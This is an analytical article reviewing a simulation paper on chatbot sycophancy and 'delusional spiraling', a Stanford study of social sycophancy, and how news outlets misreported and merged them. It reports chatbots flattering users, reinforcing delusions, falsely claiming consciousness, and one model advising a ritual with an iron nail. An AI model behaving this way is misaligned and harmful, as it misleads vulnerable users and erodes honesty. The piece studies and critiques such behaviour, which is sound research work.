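That rate also depends heavily on how skeptical the user is at the start. The paper's user initially gives the false belief a 50% chance. The same settings imply that if she started at 40%, the bot that always flatters would delude her about 26% of the time. If she started at 31%, the rate would fall to about 10%, and at 23% to about 3%. The bot amplifies whatever the user already leans toward, so someone who leans toward the truth usually becomes more confident in it.

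According to the blog post, every flattering reply raises the user's confidence in the false hypothesis, but in the simulation this happens only when she has just voiced that hypothesis. UNU and Dominguez also describe a user who returns with a bolder version of the idea each time, but the simulated user has a single yes-or-no question and can only become more or less sure of the answer.

### From an abstract bot to a designed ChatGPT

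The name ChatGPT appears only in the paper's list of references, in the titles of news stories. The authors do connect their bot to real products through the cases of Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks and through their estimate of how sycophantic current models are. Journalists could reasonably mention ChatGPT as an example of what had prompted the research, but not as what the researchers had tested.

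The claim about design has even less support. Chandra and colleagues write that sycophancy "naturally emerges" from training on human feedback. In the simulation, too, a spiral is an unplanned result of the exchange. The paper does quote Senator Amy Klobuchar, who told a congressional hearing in October 2025 that chatbots "are frequently designed to tell users what they want to hear". Even if she is right, a company can design a product to please people without intending to delude them.

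Jared Moore, a researcher who has studied the chat logs of people harmed in this way, also rejects the idea of malice. In a Stanford University article (2026), he attributes the problem more to badly calibrated social behaviour than to "the evil AI". Developers trained chatbots to be good assistants, which defer to the user and keep the conversation going, but people use them for other things.

Luke Nicholls, a psychology doctoral student at the City University of New York, made a more defensible version of the charge, based on incentives, in an interview for 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*. He doesn't think AI companies anticipated these harms, but he argues that they have reasons to make chatbots more intimate and engaging, and that doing so could plausibly increase the risk of delusions. A company that knew of this risk and accepted it would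 bear some responsibility. The simulation can't show whether any company did, because it doesn't model companies' decisions.

Ethan Mollick, the Wharton professor who shared Toor's thread on 1 April, objected to the claims of proof and design on the day the first press reports appeared. His exact wording is uncertain because the available account, a summary on Blockchain.News, mixes his points with Toor's and attributes some of them to unnamed "critics". The summary includes the criticisms that the work is a stylized model, that it does not prove design intent, and that complex mental health issues are being conflated with weak evidence.

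A stylized model is one that researchers deliberately simplify to isolate a single mechanism. That describes the paper well, as its authors would probably agree. The second criticism is also correct. The third applies more to the thread than to the paper, because Toor relied on a psychiatrist's report of hospitalized patients without citing a peer-reviewed clinical study, while the paper deals only with how beliefs form. Mollick was therefore mainly correcting the publicity, and a reporter who had read his objection could have avoided the worst headlines without reading the paper.

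### From the naive user to every rational user

The one-half figure applies only to the naive user, while the informed user's rate stays below 1.5% throughout. The Decoder, otherwise the most careful outlet, writes that "half of all simulated users" fell for constant flattery, which suggests that the result covers both types.

The paper's title makes the confusion easy, since both users are ideal Bayesians. The naive user follows Bayes' rule perfectly but gives flattery a probability of zero. Bayes' rule can never raise a probability from zero, so she would trust the bot even after a thousand replies that all agreed with her.

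A very small suspicion would change this. Suppose she thought there was a 1% chance that the bot always echoes her, and otherwise assumed it was impartial. An impartial bot agrees with her at most 60% of the time on average, so ten agreements in a row are at least 165 times as likely from a bot that always echoes her. After the tenth, she would think it more likely than not that the bot was echoing her, two replies before a fully trusting user could reach 99%. "Even a perfectly rational person" accurately describes the naive user in the technical sense, but most readers would expect a perfectly rational person to consider whether a chatbot might be flattering her.

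### From partial remedies to useless ones

The paper describes both of its remedies as valuable but neither as "a complete cure". UNU calls this assessment a "demolition" of the two solutions, but later in the same post acknowledges that together they meaningfully reduce spiraling. PPC Land, a trade site that covers online advertising, made a similar mistake in August. Its article says of restricting the bot to true facts, "It does not work," and then reports in the next sentence that spiraling "drops substantially".

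Neither remedy, nor the two together, brings the rate down to that of an impartial bot at every level of sycophancy. PPC Land reports this accurately and also gives the informed user's low rates. But a reader who stopped at "It does not work" would miss the paper's most encouraging result, that knowing a chatbot may flatter helps a lot.

### Whether real people should fare worse

Chandra and colleagues call their ideal users a "theoretical upper bound" on how robust people can be against sycophantic chatbots. The Decoder concluded that real people should fare worse. That doesn't necessarily follow, because some errors in reasoning make a person more resistant to spirals. Someone who mistakenly gives each reply half the weight it deserves needs a surplus of 23 misleading replies to become 99% confident in a false belief, while the ideal user needs 12. With an impartial bot, the ideal user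 is wrongly convinced in up to one conversation in 130, and the overcautious person in fewer than one in 10,000.

The other difference is that the simulated user learns everything from the bot. If the naive user also heard one fact from an honest source each round, and trusted it as much as she trusted the bot, a bot that always flatters would delude her about a third of the time instead of half under the paper's settings. The honest facts don't help more because, once she is convinced, the bot adds a misleading reply every round, while honest facts favour the truth by only three to two. She would need more than five honest facts per round to recover.

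Two extensions of the model, both by the same three researchers in India, examine outside influence in more detail. In *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026) treat the user's belief as a ball in a landscape of valleys. Flattery deepens the valleys until the ball is stuck in one, but outside evidence can push it out if it is strong and authentic enough. Evidence selected by the chatbot helps less, because even a factual bot can keep choosing facts that support the user's belief, so the paper recommends checking the bot's sources.

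Their second paper, *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026), criticizes earlier models, including the Chandra paper's, for assuming that only the chatbot influences the user. Ghosh and colleagues simulate a social network in which each person talks to a chatbot and is also influenced by acquaintances' opinions. Contact with acquaintances doesn't end the delusion, because they share it. The network escapes only when the researchers give a few well-connected members accurate information. Those members move steadily toward the truth regardless of what everyone else thinks, so the researchers built part of the recovery into the model. Neither paper uses data from real people to set its parameters.

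These results suggest that the "upper bound" fits some people better than others. An ordinary user who asks a chatbot about vaccines but can also consult a doctor or a newspaper is in a much better position than the simulated user. Torres, who cut ties with his family on his chatbot's advice, was closer to the simulated user's position. An isolated person who also wants to be flattered might well do worse than the simulated user, but the simulation doesn't show that people in general would.

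### The estimate of 50 to 70%

The strongest link between the simulation and real chatbots is a single sentence in which Chandra and colleagues report that Fanous and colleagues "measure π to be 50%–70%" in leading models. PPC Land understandably repeated it. The three models in the Fanous study gave in to users' objections in 56.71% (ChatGPT) to 62.47% (Gemini) of cases, so the Chandra paper's range is a loose rounding of these results.

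But most of those changes were from a wrong answer to a right one. A chatbot that accepts a valid correction counts as sycophantic in that study, though it might just be honest. By contrast, π covers only replies chosen because they support the user.

The model's results depend heavily on the value chosen for π. Once the naive user is nearly certain of the false belief, she voices it in almost every round. A bot that can fabricate then gives her misleading replies more than half the time only if π is above one sixth, or about 17%. Below that value, its honest replies tend to pull her back toward the truth, and she becomes deluded only through a run of bad luck. Hearing one honest outside fact per round would double the threshold to one third. The figure for all changes of answer, 58%, is far above both thresholds, while the figure for changes from right to wrong, 14.7%, is just below the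 lower one. Neither figure measures π, so they don't show which side of the threshold real chatbots are on. Ghosh and colleagues also find a threshold in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, where two stable, opposed beliefs appear only once flattery is strong enough to outweigh the user's tendency to return to doubt.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) defines "sycophancy rate" differently again, as how often user pressure turns a correct answer into a wrong one. It separately measures how often good evidence turns a wrong answer into a correct one. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) finds no consistent evidence of a shared mechanism behind behaviours called sycophantic, and suggests that the label covers several distinct phenomena. If so, no single value of π could describe a chatbot, even on one topic.

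Real conversations that ended in harm also look less uniform than the simulated ones. In the logs behind *The Dynamics of Delusion*, chatbots endorsed a delusion in 28.6% of their messages and users did so in 15.3% of theirs. These percentages can't be converted into a value of π, because most messages on both sides contained no delusional claim, so the chatbot often had nothing delusional to agree or disagree with.

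The model also keeps π fixed throughout a conversation. Ghosh and colleagues describe an extension by Gallacher in which the bot becomes more or less sycophantic depending on how satisfied the user is. This speeds up the spiral, and a bot can become sycophantic without starting out that way. Researchers can test whether real chatbots change during a long conversation.

### Five chatbots, one delusional conversation

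The most informative such test in the spring of 2026 came from the City University of New York and King's College London. In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) gave five chatbots the same conversation with a delusional user and compared how each continued it. They posted the preprint on 15 April, two weeks after the first reports on the simulation.

The user was Lee, a fictional man who is depressed and withdrawn and comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. A researcher played Lee in a real 116-turn conversation with OpenAI's GPT-5.0 Instant, guided by published cases and by psychiatrists who had treated similar patients. By the end, the chatbot had taken the name Anima, claimed to be conscious and helped Lee keep a log of evidence for his belief.

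The researchers then gave each of the five models none of this conversation, the first 50 turns or all of it, as if the model had written the chatbot's side. Then they sent a new message from Lee. In one message he proposes to stop his psychiatric medication, in another he proposes to cut off his family, and in a third he hints at suicide. They sent every model twelve messages at all three conversation lengths and four more only after the full conversation, which produced 200 replies.

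Human raters scored 195 replies from 0 to 3 on several kinds of behaviour, without knowing which model had written each one. The risk score is the average of four ratings: accepting the delusion, adding to it, advising Lee to act on it and making misleading claims about AI. The safety score is the average of four others: challenging the delusion, showing concern, referring Lee to other people for help and calming the conversation.

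| Model | Mean risk (0–3) | Mean safety (0–3) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 |

The models fall into an upper and a lower group, with statistically significant differences between every pair of models from different groups and none within a group. Grok went wrong even without prior conversation. When Lee's first message described a malevolent being in his mirror, Grok told him to drive an iron nail through the glass while reciting a psalm backward.

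Longer conversations also affected the models differently. GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after all 116, while Claude and GPT-5.2 became more protective. The simulation uses a fixed sycophancy rate, which fits neither pattern, so it may understate the danger of a long conversation with a chatbot like GPT-4o and overstate it for one that becomes more cautious.

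The raters scored praise separately from acceptance of the delusion, and praise was not consistently associated with risk. GPT-4o averaged 2.13 for accepting Lee's claims but only 1.00 for praising him. This supports Chandra and colleagues' choice to model sycophancy as confirmation of an opinion and leave compliments out.

The results are hard to reconcile with the claim that a spiral is guaranteed. Two products on the market at the time mostly refused to confirm the delusion, even after a transcript in which earlier replies attributed to them had encouraged it. Nicholls told Futurism, in remarks that PC Gamer quoted, that reinforcing delusions is "not an inherent property of the technology". This fits the simulation, in which a bot with a low enough π rarely causes a spiral. But the test used an invented user, so it can't show how often real people who talk to the safer models become deluded.

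The study has other limits. The researchers collected only one reply for nearly every combination of model, message and length, and a single rater scored 135 of the 195 replies. They used the developer interface, which can behave differently from the consumer app. The GPT-4o version they tested dated from May 2024, before the especially sycophantic update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) criticizes the small number of models and the loosely controlled script. It also objects that the delusion was not about the AI, which is hard to reconcile with a transcript in which the chatbot claims to be a conscious partner.

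Another audit, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), compared the developers' interface with the ordinary chat window in 56 conversations of 20 turns. Its research assistants noted that GPT-4o claimed consciousness and reinforced delusions, while GPT-5 more often pushed back. One also observed that GPT-5 tended to make a short remark that seemed to validate the user's conspiracy belief before correcting it. A simulation with only two kinds of reply, flattering and impartial, cannot represent a reply that combines them.

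*DelusionEval* (2026) tested newer chatbots on the conversation histories of people who had experienced delusions, and again found large differences between chatbots. On its four measures of delusional behaviour, Claude Opus 4.7's rates ranged from 12 to 52%, and Grok 4.20's from 62 to 85%. Longer histories substantially increased this behaviour across the models as a whole, so the growing caution that Nicholls and colleagues saw in two chatbots may not hold for other conversations or later versions.

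## How the paper was merged with a Stanford study

Several reports in April covered both the simulation by Chandra and colleagues and the Cheng study, which *Science* had published on 26 March, six days before the first press reports on the simulation. The Cheng study tested real chatbots and real people, but it examined how people judge their own conduct in personal conflicts. By 7 April, one outlet was presenting the two papers as a single study of false beliefs.

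### What the Cheng study measured

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues examined what they call social sycophancy, in which a chatbot affirms the user's actions, perspective or self-image. Most earlier tests had measured only whether a chatbot agreed with explicit claims, such as "Nice is the capital of France."

The researchers first sent 11,587 prompts to 11 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. Another AI model then judged whether the replies approved of what the user had done or planned to do. The prompts came from three collections:

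| Prompts | Number | Models' average approval | People's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 48% higher than people's | 39% |
| Reddit posts about personal conflicts, with the poster judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 51% | 0% |
| Statements about harmful acts, such as faking a supervisor's signature | 6,560 | 47% | No baseline given |

The figure for the Reddit posts is zero because the researchers chose only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

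Most outlets repeated the result that the models affirmed users 49% more often than people did. The 49% is probably a gap in percentage points, because the three figures in the table (48, 51 and 47) also average about 49, and a ratio can't be calculated for the Reddit posts, where the human rate is zero. On the general requests for advice, the models' rate would then be about 87% and the human rate 39%. That is a larger difference than "49% more often" suggests, which sounds like 149 approvals from chatbots for every 100 from people.

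The rates for general advice and harmful acts also leave out replies that neither explicitly approved nor explicitly disapproved. For a typical model, this left 885 of the 3,027 replies to requests for advice and 1,432 of the 6,560 replies about harmful acts. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in their preprint, posted under the same title in October, that human raters could not reliably tell implicit approval from neutrality. They report that other ways of counting also showed models endorsing users far more than people do.

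The second part of the study was three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four Reddit disputes, without knowing the community's verdict, and read one reply that either supported or criticized them. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing.

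| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right, after support compared with criticism | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply labelled as coming from an AI or a person | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Own conflict, discussed in a live chat | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

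The effects are smallest in the most realistic experiment. Judging from the percentages, the supportive chatbot's users rated themselves at about 5.2 for being in the right, compared with about 4.2 for the critical chatbot's users. Their willingness to repair the relationship was about 4.4, slightly above the middle of the scale, compared with about 4.9 for the critical chatbot's users.

None of the experiments had a neutral condition because, the researchers explain, people often took neutral replies as approval. For the live chat, they instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and another to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The experiments therefore show that support and criticism have different effects, but not how much of the difference comes from support making people surer of themselves and how much from criticism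 making them less sure.

Participants also preferred the chatbot that supported them. They rated its replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the live chat, they trusted it 8 to 9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. Cheng and colleagues argue that this preference gives companies little reason to reduce sycophancy.

The researchers in the Cheng study did not measure delusions. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* quotes a psychiatric definition of a delusion as a fixed belief that does not change when the person meets conflicting evidence. Participants in the Cheng study gave their ratings after one session, and the researchers did not then test whether conflicting evidence would change their minds. For the live chat, the researchers had asked for ambiguous conflicts, and no independent judge had decided who was at fault. Some participants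 who came away feeling more in the right may therefore have been correct.

### From a shared topic to a "joint study"

The Cheng study mentions delusions as background. Its summary cites high-profile cases that linked sycophancy to delusions, self-harm and suicide, then raises the question of whether flattery also has subtler effects on the general population. Fortune (2026) included the same background on 29 March, describing sycophancy as a flaw "already tied to some high-profile cases of delusional and suicidal behavior". News coverage had therefore already mentioned the Stanford study and delusions together before the press took up the simulation.

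Some summaries of the Cheng study outside the press were also loose. Stanford University (2026) described the research as a study of interpersonal advice but reported that users became "less empathetic", although the experiments measured willingness to repair a relationship, not empathy. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a later letter in *Science*, overstates the research by crediting it with establishing a causal link between "model alignment strategies" and human behaviour. The researchers had varied only the instructions to a chatbot or the text of a reply.

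The Decoder kept the two papers apart and cited the Cheng study only as support. The AI Corner made a much stronger connection: "Then Stanford published proof it was worse than MIT modeled." The two papers share no measurement that would allow this comparison. The simulation gives the probability of reaching 99% confidence in a false belief, while the Cheng study gives approval rates and ratings of personal conflicts. The newsletter correctly places the *Science* article a month after the simulation, but its chronology is misleading because the Stanford preprint, with most of the same results, had appeared months before the simulation.

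The AI Corner adds that every model "failed". The Stanford study had no pass mark, and the 11 models differed in how often they approved of users' actions.

Asianet Newsable, an Indian news site, and the Daily Mail both ran the two papers as one story. Asianet first reports that researchers from MIT and Stanford found that chatbots are overly agreeable, then states that this can lead to what researchers call a "delusion spiral". Under a heading with that phrase, and without identifying which study it means, it writes that "the study showed" chatbots agree more than half the time when users express clearly wrong opinions, which is more often than a person would.

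The figure is probably the 51% from the Reddit posts. Those posts are about conduct the community had judged to be wrong, such as how someone treated a relative or a housemate. Asianet applies the figure to chatbots that agree with false opinions, then explains in the next paragraph how such agreement turns a small doubt into a firm false belief. A reader would conclude that researchers had watched real chatbots lead people into delusion, which neither team did.

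Asianet then attributes the social effects to the spiral. "According to Stanford researchers," it writes, "this cycle" can make people less likely to apologize. The Stanford experiments had no such cycle, since most participants read a single reply, the rest had one short conversation, and the researchers did not follow anyone over time.

The article later separates the teams, but its description of the simulation contradicts itself. It reports 10,000 simulations with an AI that "always agreed", then says a little agreement was enough to make the imaginary user almost certain of something false. In fact, at the lowest level of flattery above zero, at most about 3% of naive users became that certain of a falsehood.

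The section on the Stanford study is better, but it says that all 2,400-plus participants shared personal conflicts, when only 800 did. It also says that the comparison group received "normal" responses. Readers would take this to mean an ordinary chatbot's replies, but the comparison replies told people they were in the wrong. The researchers' measurements show that an ordinary chatbot resembles the flattering version.

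On 7 April Inshorts condensed Asianet's article into a brief that begins with "A joint MIT and Stanford study". The two papers share no authors, and Asianet had correctly reported that one was on a preprint server and the other in *Science*. The mistake is understandable, because Asianet's opening paragraphs attribute a single finding to both teams. Five days earlier, Inshorts had called the simulation "a new MIT study" without mentioning Stanford. The later brief also lists "reducing critical thinking" among the harms, though Asianet had only recommended that developers design chatbots to encourage critical thinking.

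TelecomLive's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and other AI chatbots may be damaging how you*, an undated excerpt from a longer article, still refers to "two major studies from MIT and Stanford", but it attributes the same conclusion to both, that agreeable chatbots could push users into a "delusion spiral" and reduce personal accountability. The phrase "delusion spiral" is a clue to how the merged story spread. Chandra and colleagues write "delusional spiraling", and Inshorts wrote "delusional spiral" on 2 April, but Asianet, TelecomLive and the later Inshorts brief all use "delusion spiral". Inshorts took the phrase from Asianet. Asianet and TelecomLive probably copied it one from the other or from a common source.

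### An incident with deaths

The same phrase appears in the OECD monitor's entry for 5 April, which also names ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in the same order as Asianet. According to the entry's machine-written summary, "studies by MIT and Stanford" found that chatbots' excessive agreement leads to psychological harm, irresponsible decisions and, "in some cases, suicides". The entry lists "Physical (death)" among the types of harm.

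No one died in either study. The MIT and University of Washington study used a simulated user, and the Stanford team chose low-stakes conflicts for its live chat to limit distress. Both papers cite deaths from news reports or lawsuits in their introductions to explain why sycophancy deserves study, and the summary presented those deaths as results. Asianet's article mentions no deaths, so the monitor must have had another source, perhaps another article about the same two papers.

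The monitor distinguishes incidents, in which AI has caused harm, from hazards, in which it could. It classifies the entry as an incident, explaining that the harm is "clear and supported by empirical studies", and lists "reduced conflict resolution" as a social harm. The Cheng study is empirical and supports a version of the claim about conflict resolution, although it measured what people said they were willing to do, not whether they made up with anyone. Neither study is evidence that chatbots caused the deaths. Researchers who use the monitor to count incidents could also count a death twice if it has its own entry.

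### Elon Musk's "major problem"

Asianet's article also reports that tech leaders, "including Elon Musk, have called this a 'major problem.'" It gives no date, link or occasion for the remark and names no other leader. Because the sentence directly follows the Stanford study's results, readers would assume that Musk had commented on the research. It remains unknown what he was replying to, and "this" could mean either paper, a post on X about one of them, or sycophancy in general.

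Musk had criticized ChatGPT before. The OECD's *Elon Musk Accuses OpenAI's ChatGPT of Causing User Harm Amid Legal Disputes* (2026), another machine-written entry, dates from 27 February. It reports that he had linked ChatGPT to suicides in a legal deposition and had contrasted it with Grok, the chatbot made by his company, xAI. The entry does not connect those remarks with the simulation, which the researchers had posted only five days earlier.

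A better documented remark by Musk came too late to be Asianet's source. According to Калак, in *Elon Musk warns against “sycophantic AI” as Grok faces scrutiny*, Musk shared a post by the entrepreneur Michael Nichols in late April and added the words "Important point". Nichols had warned that an AI adviser may tell people what they want to hear rather than what they need to hear. Some users replied that Grok did the same with Musk's own views. Калак, writing for a Moldovan news site, thought the repost mainly promoted Grok as an alternative.

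Musk may have called sycophancy a major problem in early April, but his opinion adds no evidence to either paper. Asianet does not mention that he sells a competing chatbot, Grok. Of the five chatbots that Nicholls and colleagues tested on a delusional conversation that month, Grok had the highest average risk score.

### How well the two papers support each other

There is a good case for reporting the papers together, because both concern sycophancy and they complement each other. Chandra and colleagues describe how a chatbot's agreement could lead someone to certainty, but they tested no products. Cheng and colleagues found that products on the market approved of users' actions far too readily, and that a short exchange with an approving chatbot left people surer of themselves than an exchange with a critical one.

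The press paid little attention to the closest connection between the two studies. The simulated naive user goes wrong because she believes the bot is impartial. In the Cheng study, participants often described the flattering chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the experiment that varied the label on the reply, flattery had larger effects on participants who saw the adviser as more objective, both on their sense of being in the right and on their willingness to repair the relationship. The simulation would lead one to expect this, but the result is not conclusive, because the researchers measured perceived objectivity rather than assigning it at random, and people may call an adviser objective because they already agree with the advice.

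The Cheng study also helps explain why a real person might stay in a long conversation with a flattering chatbot. The simulated user continues for 100 rounds because the program requires it, but participants in the live chat said they were more inclined to return to the chatbot that had supported them. Their survey answers are weaker evidence than actual return visits, but they suggest that flattery could keep people talking.

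The two papers tested different kinds of disclosure, so their results on warnings agree less than they seem to. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. People trusted the reply less when they thought it came from an AI, but its flattery affected them just as much. They were never told that the AI flatters. The informed user in the MIT and University of Washington paper does know this, and the knowledge protects her from nearly all catastrophic spirals. A reporter who combined the two results could easily, and wrongly, conclude that telling people the truth about chatbots does not help. Cheng and colleagues themselves suggest warnings about sycophancy as a remedy worth testing.

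The two teams also define sycophancy differently. Suppose a user writes, "I think I did something wrong." The simulated sycophantic chatbot would agree, making the user more confident that she had. In the Cheng study, the sycophantic answer is "You did what's right for you", which contradicts her to comfort her. The same chatbot could therefore score high by one definition and low by the other, so the approval rates in the Cheng study cannot be used to estimate π.

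The Cheng study also doesn't confirm that the mechanism in the simulation is the one that affects people. Its exploratory analysis points to another explanation. Flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or that person's point of view, so they may have kept users focused on themselves. The simulation doesn't model attention, and its user only counts the evidence for and against a claim. The experiment by Batista and Griffiths, in which people tried to discover a rule about numbers, is closer to the simulation because the question had a correct answer.

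Together, the papers support the claim that common chatbots are too agreeable, that their agreement can affect people's judgment, and that mistakenly believing a chatbot is neutral may make the effect worse. They do not establish how often chatbot users develop delusions, or whether people who feel more in the right after a quarrel are more likely to develop them. To find out, researchers would have to follow real users over many conversations about verifiable claims.

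### Other studies with similar names or methods

A reader who searched for a Stanford study of delusional spirals would find *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, which is separate from the Cheng study and analyses real conversations in which users showed signs of delusion. Its lead author is Jared Moore of Stanford, but Myra Cheng is a co-author, which makes the two studies easier to confuse. On 20 April 2026, Stanford HAI publicised the work more widely in *AI’s ‘Delusional Spirals’ (and What to Do About Them)*, using nearly the same phrase that the press was using for the simulation.

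Dupré, in Futurism, had called the Stanford study "huge", but it covered only 19 users, though they had exchanged 391,562 messages with chatbots. The researchers found the users through a survey and a support group for people who felt harmed by chatbots, and left out chat logs without evidence of delusions. They used a language model to label the messages, and it agreed with the researchers about as well as they agreed with one another. Users expressed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs.

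More than 80% of the chatbots' messages contained signs of sycophancy. This figure is not directly comparable with the 49% from the Cheng study or the 50 to 70% that Chandra and colleagues quote, because the three measure different things. The 80% covers several kinds of flattery in conversations that the researchers selected because they went badly, so it does not show how much the same chatbots flatter users in conversations that end well.

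The chat-log study would have been the most natural of these studies to pair with the simulation, because its logs record long conversations and actual delusions. It cites earlier work on how sycophancy might produce delusional beliefs "in simulation". It also covers behavior that the simulation leaves out. For example, conversations tended to continue for much longer after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest.

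The Cool Down, an environmental news site, covered a different simulation of harmful chatbot conversations on 2 April, the same week as the first reports on the Chandra paper. Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab had started with 18 publicly reported cases in which chatbot conversations had worsened a person's psychosis, depression, anorexia or another condition, and used them to simulate more than 2,000 scenarios. A co-author with a background in psychology checked a random sample for plausibility, and an AI model then sorted the conversations by type of harm.

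The headline "MIT simulation of chatbot delusions" could fairly describe either project. But the Media Lab's conversations are written out in words and cover several mental health conditions, and the team wanted to map what can go wrong. Pataranutaporn presented the work as a first step while better data and good studies of people were lacking.

On 4 April, Gujarat Samachar combined the simulation with yet another paper, this one on knowledge collapse, the idea that heavy reliance on AI could erode what people collectively know. This probably explains why its headline was about critical thinking.

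The merged reports left out the University of Washington, as did most reports on the simulation alone. They also left out Carnegie Mellon University, where one of the Cheng study's authors works. Asianet, TelecomLive, the later Inshorts brief and the OECD entry named MIT and Stanford, the two most famous of the four universities behind the papers. UNU wrote of "the MIT paper", and PPC Land put only MIT in its August headline.

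## How "AI psychosis" and its case histories framed the story

Chandra and colleagues had already connected their simulation to mental illness, so journalists did not have to. Their abstract begins with "AI psychosis", in quotation marks, as another name for delusional spiraling. Two sentences later, they say they will examine the causal link between sycophancy and "AI-induced psychosis", a phrase that already implies a cause and that they write without quotation marks. They open the introduction with the case of Eugene Torres, then cite almost 300 similar cases, at least 14 deaths and 5 wrongful death lawsuits before presenting the model.

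The researchers cite these cases as the reason for their work, as is common in papers. But they use "delusional spiraling" both for what happened to real people and for an imaginary user's growing confidence in a wrong answer. Someone who reads that spirals have been linked to deaths and that sycophancy causes spirals can easily conclude that the researchers traced the deaths to sycophancy. The OECD monitor's entry contains much the same mistake.

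On 8 April, The Conversation (2026) reported research showing that media coverage of chatbots and mental health already focused on psychosis and suicide. The paper's evidence of harm comes largely from newspapers. Kashmir Hill of the *New York Times* wrote or co-wrote four of the articles the paper cites, including its sources for Torres, the deaths and the lawsuits. Outlets that repeated these cases in April 2026 were therefore repeating press reports from 2025 that were now linked to university research.

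### Who counted the cases, deaths and lawsuits

The paper takes the figure of almost 300 cases from a 2025 *Bloomberg Businessweek* article, which attributes it to the Human Line Project, a support and advocacy group. Etienne Brisson, a business coach in Quebec, founded the group in March 2025. A relative of his had come to believe that his chatbot was sentient and capable of love, and was in a psychiatric hospital at the time.

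In *Meet the Quebecer leading the human resistance against AI*, Patriquin (2025) describes how the group collects its cases. Brisson began by sending questionnaires to more than 100 people who had posted about such experiences, mostly on Reddit. Ten replied in the first week, and six of them reported hospitalizations or deaths. Staff and volunteers still search online forums and send questionnaires to victims or their worried friends and relatives. The questions include whether the victim has lost a job or believes the AI is alive. By late November 2025, the group had documented more than 240 cases.

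The process doesn't require a diagnosis or medical records, and the people who respond already suspect that a chatbot did harm. The collection is good evidence that such episodes happen, but it can't show how common they are or what caused them. Patriquin calls the cases a small sample of the hundreds of thousands of users who, by OpenAI's figures, may be in a mental health emergency or planning suicide. That comparison is doubtful because chatbots may not have caused those users' crises.

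For the deaths and lawsuits, the paper cites Hill's *New York Times* article of 6 November 2025, *Lawsuits Blame ChatGPT for Suicides and Harmful Delusions*. The paper says serious cases of delusional spiraling "have been linked to" the deaths, but doesn't say who linked them. The article's title mentions suicides and delusions separately, so some of the 14 people may not have had delusions.

Some of these counts are now out of date. The Logic reported in 2026 that Human Line had helped 357 people since its founding, though it may have documented a different number of cases. On 16 October, Tech Justice Law (2026), an American legal group, announced three more lawsuits against OpenAI, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. No updated figure for the 14 deaths is known. Moen (2026) reviewed court records in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, published on an app maker's website, and found that as of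 25 October no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury. Some cases had been settled, which does not establish what caused the death or injury.

The sources also partly concern the same people, so a newspaper story, a lawsuit, a case count and an academic study may look more independent than they are. Allan Brooks, the paper's example of someone who believed he had made a mathematical discovery, received one of Brisson's questionnaires after posting on Reddit. He became Human Line's first employee in September 2025, and the group referred him to the lawyers who are now suing OpenAI on his behalf. The *New York Times* also found him through Reddit. According to The Logic, Human Line referred 12 of the 19 people in Stanford's study of chat logs.

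### Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks

Torres began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025, and within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. The paper reports that he had no history of mental illness and that he took more ketamine on the chatbot's advice.

If Torres took more ketamine, he must have been taking some already. Ketamine is an anaesthetic that can cause hallucinations and feelings of unreality, so it is hard to know how much the chatbot contributed to his beliefs. Chandra and colleagues say he increased his use on the chatbot's advice but don't discuss the drug as a possible cause of those beliefs. Like the paper, The Decoder told Torres's story before explaining the simulation, so it is natural to read the simulation as an explanation of what happened to him. But the simulated bot gives no advice about drugs or anything else.

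The paper mentions Brooks's case only briefly, but the *New York Times* told it at length, and DT Next reprinted the account. In May 2025, Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain pi after his eight-year-old son showed him a video about it. ChatGPT praised his remarks about mathematics, and over the next three weeks it helped him develop a theory that he came to believe could break the encryption protecting global payments. He wrote 90,000 words to ChatGPT, which wrote more than a million in reply. He also sent warnings to security agencies, skipped meals and lost sleep.

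Clinicians disagreed about whether Brooks had been psychotic. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who reviewed hundreds of pages of the conversation, saw "signs of a manic episode with psychotic features". Brooks regularly used cannabis and used more as his stress grew, which Vasan considered significant because cannabis can cause psychosis. Brooks replied that he had smoked for decades without psychological problems. The therapist he began seeing in July did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional.

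Other writers left out this uncertainty when they retold the story. Toor's thread and Inshorts kept little except the 300 hours, and Edwards's essay also omitted the doubts. The McGill Office for Science and Society's *A Journey into “AI Psychosis”* gives more detail and is careful about the label, but it too says that Brooks had no history of mental illness and does not mention the cannabis or the clinicians' disagreement.

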